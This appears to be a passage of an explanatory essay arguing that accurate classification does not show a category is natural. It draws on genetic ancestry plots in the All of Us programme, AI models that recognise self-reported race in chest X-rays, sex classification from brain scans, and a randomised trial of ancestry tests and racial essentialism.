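Accurate classification is not evidence of why groups differ. A program could probably distinguish bricklayers from office workers using photographs of their hands, because laying bricks changes a person's hands. Institutions can also create the differences that a classifier finds, as the bank did when its charges caused two groups' default rates to diverge.

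Accuracy also doesn't show a gap between the groups. If people lived evenly spaced along a 100-kilometre road with a county border at the halfway point, a program that knew each person's location to within about a kilometre would name the right county for 99% of them. It would do just as well if the government moved the border 20 kilometres, so its accuracy can't show that the border is in the right place.

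### Two pictures of the same Americans

Geneticists have argued over whether a well-known plot of Americans' DNA showed gaps that do not exist. The plot appeared in *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which described the genomes of 245,388 participants in a US health study that aims to enrol at least a million people. Of the participants described, 46% belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The plot showed each participant as a dot, coloured by self-described race, and the races appeared as separate blobs.

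Making the plot took two steps. Principal component analysis first replaced thousands of genetic variants with a few axes. Each axis is a weighted sum of the variants, chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) then reduced those axes to two dimensions. It links each person to their nearest genetic neighbours, then places linked people close together and unlinked people further apart.

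The plot therefore preserves much of who is most similar to whom. It doesn't reliably show how far apart the blobs are or how crowded each one is, because UMAP measures closeness relative to each person's surroundings. Suppose 1,000 people have less than 10% African ancestry, another 1,000 have more than 80%, and 100 are spread evenly in between. On a line from 0% to 100%, those 100 would span 70% of the length. In a UMAP plot, they might shrink to a thin thread or merge into one of two large blobs.

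Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* that UMAP can exaggerate differences and introduce patterns that are not in the data. They also consider it poorly suited to genetic ancestry, because mixing between populations is additive. A person with half their ancestry from each of two populations should fall about halfway between them, and a method based on weighted sums will usually put them there.

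Bick and colleagues' paper was less one-sided than the plot. They assigned ancestry labels with a classifier trained on 3,202 reference genomes rather than from the clusters in the plot. Beside the plot, they showed every participant's proportions of six ancestries, so a careful reader could see that many people were mixed. But they also called the six groups "distinct and coherent", which could reinforce the impression of separate types.

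Gouveia and colleagues analysed 230,016 unrelated participants in the same programme and plotted the principal components directly. They found gradients rather than separate clusters. Black participants were spread along a line between the African and European reference samples, while Hispanic participants filled nearly the whole triangle between the African, European and Native American ones. The overall pattern was the same for participants born in the United States and those born elsewhere.

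Individuals varied widely around the group averages. Black participants had 83% African ancestry on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and 483 of them (about 1%) had at least half European ancestry. Hispanic participants averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, with standard deviations of about 17 to 23 percentage points. Their averages also differed by location, with African ancestry at 32% in New York and 4% in New Mexico.

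Gouveia and colleagues calculated that 93.4% of genetic variance was within racial and ethnic groups. F<sub>ST</sub>, a standard measure of the difference between groups that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.042. Classification can be accurate even when differences are this small. If 4.2% of a normally distributed trait's variance lay between two equal groups, a classifier using that trait alone would identify 58% of people correctly. With 100 unrelated traits of that kind, it would identify 98%. Genomes contain millions of variants, so a classifier could guess many participants' self-described race even though there is no genetic gap between the groups.

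Sampling can also create gaps between populations. Geneticists often use reference collections of people from selected populations around the world. Gouveia and colleagues compared those collections with the participants in All of Us, who filled most of the gaps on the five main axes of genetic variation, so some of the apparent distance between populations had come from who was missing from the collections.

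Gouveia and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of a sample influences both its principal components and their estimates of ancestry, so principal components are not a neutral view either. To calculate the estimates, they used a program that sorted reference genomes into 13 ancestral clusters, and then described each participant as a mixture of those clusters. Even when researchers describe ancestry as a gradient, they have to name its end points and choose how many to use.

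West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index, even after Gouveia and colleagues adjusted for social and environmental factors. A single "African ancestry" category would partly hide this difference because the two associations would offset each other in the average. The adjustment covered only the factors the researchers had measured, so the result does not establish a genetic cause.

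The two teams studied largely the same people. The later team used about 2 million variants, compared with about 151,000 for the earlier one, but the pictures probably differ mainly because of how the data were displayed, since UMAP also started from principal components. Neither picture could show that race is natural, although the blobs made it look more natural.

### Race in an X-ray

Models that recognise race in medical images are a harder case, because nobody knows exactly what they detect. Radiologists generally can't recognise race from these images. Gichoya and colleagues trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race. They then tested each model on new images and looked for simpler explanations of its success. The table shows the area under the curve for recognising Black patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

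| What the model used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it had trained on | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The information was spread throughout the images. In most cases, models recognised race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They still recognised it after the researchers had filtered out so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. They also did better than chance on images of four pixels by four.

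When Gichoya and colleagues trained a model on data in which diseases were equally common in each racial group, the figure fell to 0.75, which fits less well with the conclusion that disease explains little. Some of the drop may have occurred because balancing a dataset usually leaves fewer training images.

Many small differences could add up to accurate classification, which may be why no single cause was found. If a model's scores are normally distributed, an area under the curve of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between the groups. About 80 unrelated features, each differing by 0.3 standard deviations, would together produce that gap, and removing any one of them would barely reduce it. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible, though the features they combined fell far short of the model's performance.

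Some of these features might be inherited. Others might result from diet, work, pollution or medical care, which affect the body and differ by race in the United States. Still others might come from the way the images were taken rather than from the body, if hospitals tend to photograph different patients in different ways. The classifier could learn from any of these features.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) have since tested some of these possibilities in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. They reduced nearly 300,000 images to the share of pixels at each shade of grey, removing all structure. Their best model still distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an area under the curve of 0.77. Those shades could reflect body build or the machine's settings. But the figure was 0.99 when they used whole images from one model of scanner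 with the voltage and exposure held fixed, so those settings can't be the main explanation.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to find which features of an X-ray affect a classifier's predictions. They trained a second model to redraw an X-ray with one feature made stronger or weaker, then checked how the classifier's prediction changed. The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when bones were more visible, and less likely to when the upper lung was larger or the collarbone was higher.

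A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists judged that the lung and collarbone features were probably confounders, linked to race through some other factor. For example, the collarbone looks higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, and White patients made up a larger share of this dataset's bedside images than of its other images. Visible bones might indicate greater bone density, but the panel noted that living conditions can affect density too. Gichoya and colleagues' models still did well with the brightest areas clipped, so bone may help a classifier without being necessary.

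Other studies point to how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by William Lotter that found the position of the patient and machine to be a major contributor. Burns and colleagues did not list position among the factors they held fixed, so their result does not rule this out.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that models distinguish races by how the images were taken rather than by anatomy. The study used an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. On a test with known answers, the system's top description scored only 47%, so its account of an unknown difference needs further testing before it can be accepted as an explanation.

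*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and the race predictions did not transfer well. It attributes this to the models inferring race from other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups. The chest X-ray models did transfer, which suggests that they rely on something more widespread than one hospital's practices. But that could still be a nationwide pattern in medical practice or living conditions.

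The cause therefore remains unsettled. Ordinary measurements can contain information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and see no conflict between this definition and their results.

A model's ability to recognise race also doesn't show that it uses race for another task. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze the part that processes images, and tested how well its internal features predicted race. The area under the curve was 0.64 on new images from the same collection and 0.62 on images from another, far below the figures for models trained to recognise race. Cropping the images to the lungs barely affected diagnosis. It lowered the second figure to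 0.59 but did not lower the first.

### Mosaic brains that a model can still sort

The dispute over sex differences in the brain seems to involve two contradictory findings. The neuroscientist Daphna Joel and colleagues analysed brain scans of 1,400 people from four datasets. The review *Pain mechanisms in the transgender individual* reports that they found substantial overlap between women and men in every region and connection they examined. *Microchimerism and the need to rethink sex and gender binaries* quotes Joel's conclusion that most brains are unique mosaics of features, some more common in women and others more common in men, and do not fit into two distinct categories.

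Adam Chekroud and colleagues, however, built a model that identified people's sex from the overall pattern of their brain structure with 93% accuracy. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*, which reviews the dispute, notes that Chekroud's team did not consider the two findings incompatible.

A classifier using 100 of the invented traits is right 93% of the time, the same accuracy as Chekroud's, even though nearly everyone is a mosaic. An average person has 56 traits on the side typical of their own group and 44 on the side typical of the other, and almost nobody has as many as 75 on their own side.

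Critics have called Joel's study methodologically faulty and its interpretation misleading. Arithmetic supports one of their points, that mosaics alone are weak evidence against distinct types. Suppose two groups differ by two standard deviations on each of ten unrelated traits. A classifier would be right 99.9% of the time, but only 18% of people would have all ten traits on their own group's side of the midpoint. A strict test of consistency would therefore count most people as mosaics, even in groups this distinct.

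To judge whether a category is natural, it is better to ask how much one feature reveals about the others than how accurately people can be classified. Joel (2012), in *Genetic-gonadal-genitals sex (3G-sex) and the misconception of brain and gender*, points out that chromosomes, gonads and genitals are consistent with one another in about 99% of people, so knowing one usually reveals the rest. She argues that people wrongly expect the same consistency from brains and behaviour. In the example with small differences, if someone has the form of one trait that is more common in men, the chance that a second trait also takes the form more common in men is only 51%.

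Real brain measurements are related to one another, partly because of overall brain size, so they will not match these figures exactly. Men's brains are about 9% to 12% larger on average, and a classifier given absolute volumes can use this difference in many measurements at once. Researchers disagree about what sex differences remain after adjusting for brain size. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* cites work on 40,028 people in which Williams and colleagues found sex differences in several structural measures after correcting for brain and body size. They also criticised earlier studies for small samples and inadequate adjustment.

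Even if a large difference between women's and men's brains remained after every adjustment, that would not establish its cause, because experience also changes the brain. The case for sex as a biological category rests on reproduction, and would be just as strong if no model could distinguish women's brains from men's. A category can be natural in one respect and still be a poor predictor of most of its members' other traits.

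### What DNA tests do to beliefs about race

People may still make the faulty inference that a category is natural because it can be classified accurately. Ancestry tests are a good case to study because they sort a customer's DNA into groups that resemble familiar races, such as European, sub-Saharan African and Asian. By 2018 companies had sold more than 26 million tests. Some social scientists feared that the tests would strengthen essentialism, while others hoped that unexpected results would weaken it.

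Customer surveys can't easily show which of these views is right, because people's reasons for buying the tests may be connected to what they already think about race. Kampourakis and Fux describe a survey by the sociologist Wendy Roth in which 57.5% of 482 test-takers mentioned curiosity about their racial or ethnic ancestry as a reason.

Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020), in *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, therefore ran the first randomised trial on this question. They recruited White Americans who had never taken a genetic ancestry test but were willing to, and randomly chose half to receive one. The final sample contained 802 people. Participants answered nine questions about whether genes divide people into fixed races with different abilities, once before the tests and again about 11 months later. The second survey came about eight months after the results,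 so it measured lasting changes rather than first reactions.

On average, essentialism hardly changed among test-takers, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Scores started at about 0.47 in both groups, and neither group's later change was statistically significant.

They then divided participants by their answers to two genetics questions: whether every cell contains DNA, which 92% answered correctly, and whether people share more than half their genes with mice, which 33% answered correctly. In the table, positive numbers mean that essentialism increased, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

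| Genetic knowledge | Change among test-takers | Change among people not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.006 | +0.005 |
| None | +0.058* | +0.013 |
| Low | +0.004 | +0.018* |
| High | −0.040* | −0.015 |
| None or low, combined | +0.009 | +0.017* |
| Medium or high, combined | −0.025* | −0.010 |

Roth and colleagues conclude that the tests may polarise people, reducing essentialism among those who understand genetics and increasing it among those who don't. The evidence for the reduction is stronger because the reduction appears with both ways of dividing the sample. But essentialism also fell slightly among people with high knowledge who took no test, so the extra decline among test-takers was about 0.025.

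The evidence for an increase comes from only 21 test-takers with no genetic knowledge. When the researchers combined them with the low-knowledge group, the increase was smaller among test-takers than among people who had not been tested. In a separate analysis, the test's effect differed significantly between people with no knowledge and those with high knowledge. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know more about genetics may differ in other ways, such as being more open to new ideas.

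Sixty-one percent of test-takers learned from their results that they had non-European ancestry they had not reported beforehand, but this did not significantly change their essentialism, whatever their genetic knowledge. This is evidence against the hope that a surprising result will by itself make racial boundaries seem less real.

What people read about genetics may affect their belief in essential differences between groups more than their own test results do. Roth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reading articles that described genetic tests as able to reveal a person's race, or that stressed genetic differences between groups, increased this belief. A news story about an AI that recognises race from X-rays is more like those articles than like a personal test report. It presents a striking fact about a whole category, usually without explaining what the model might have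 detected.
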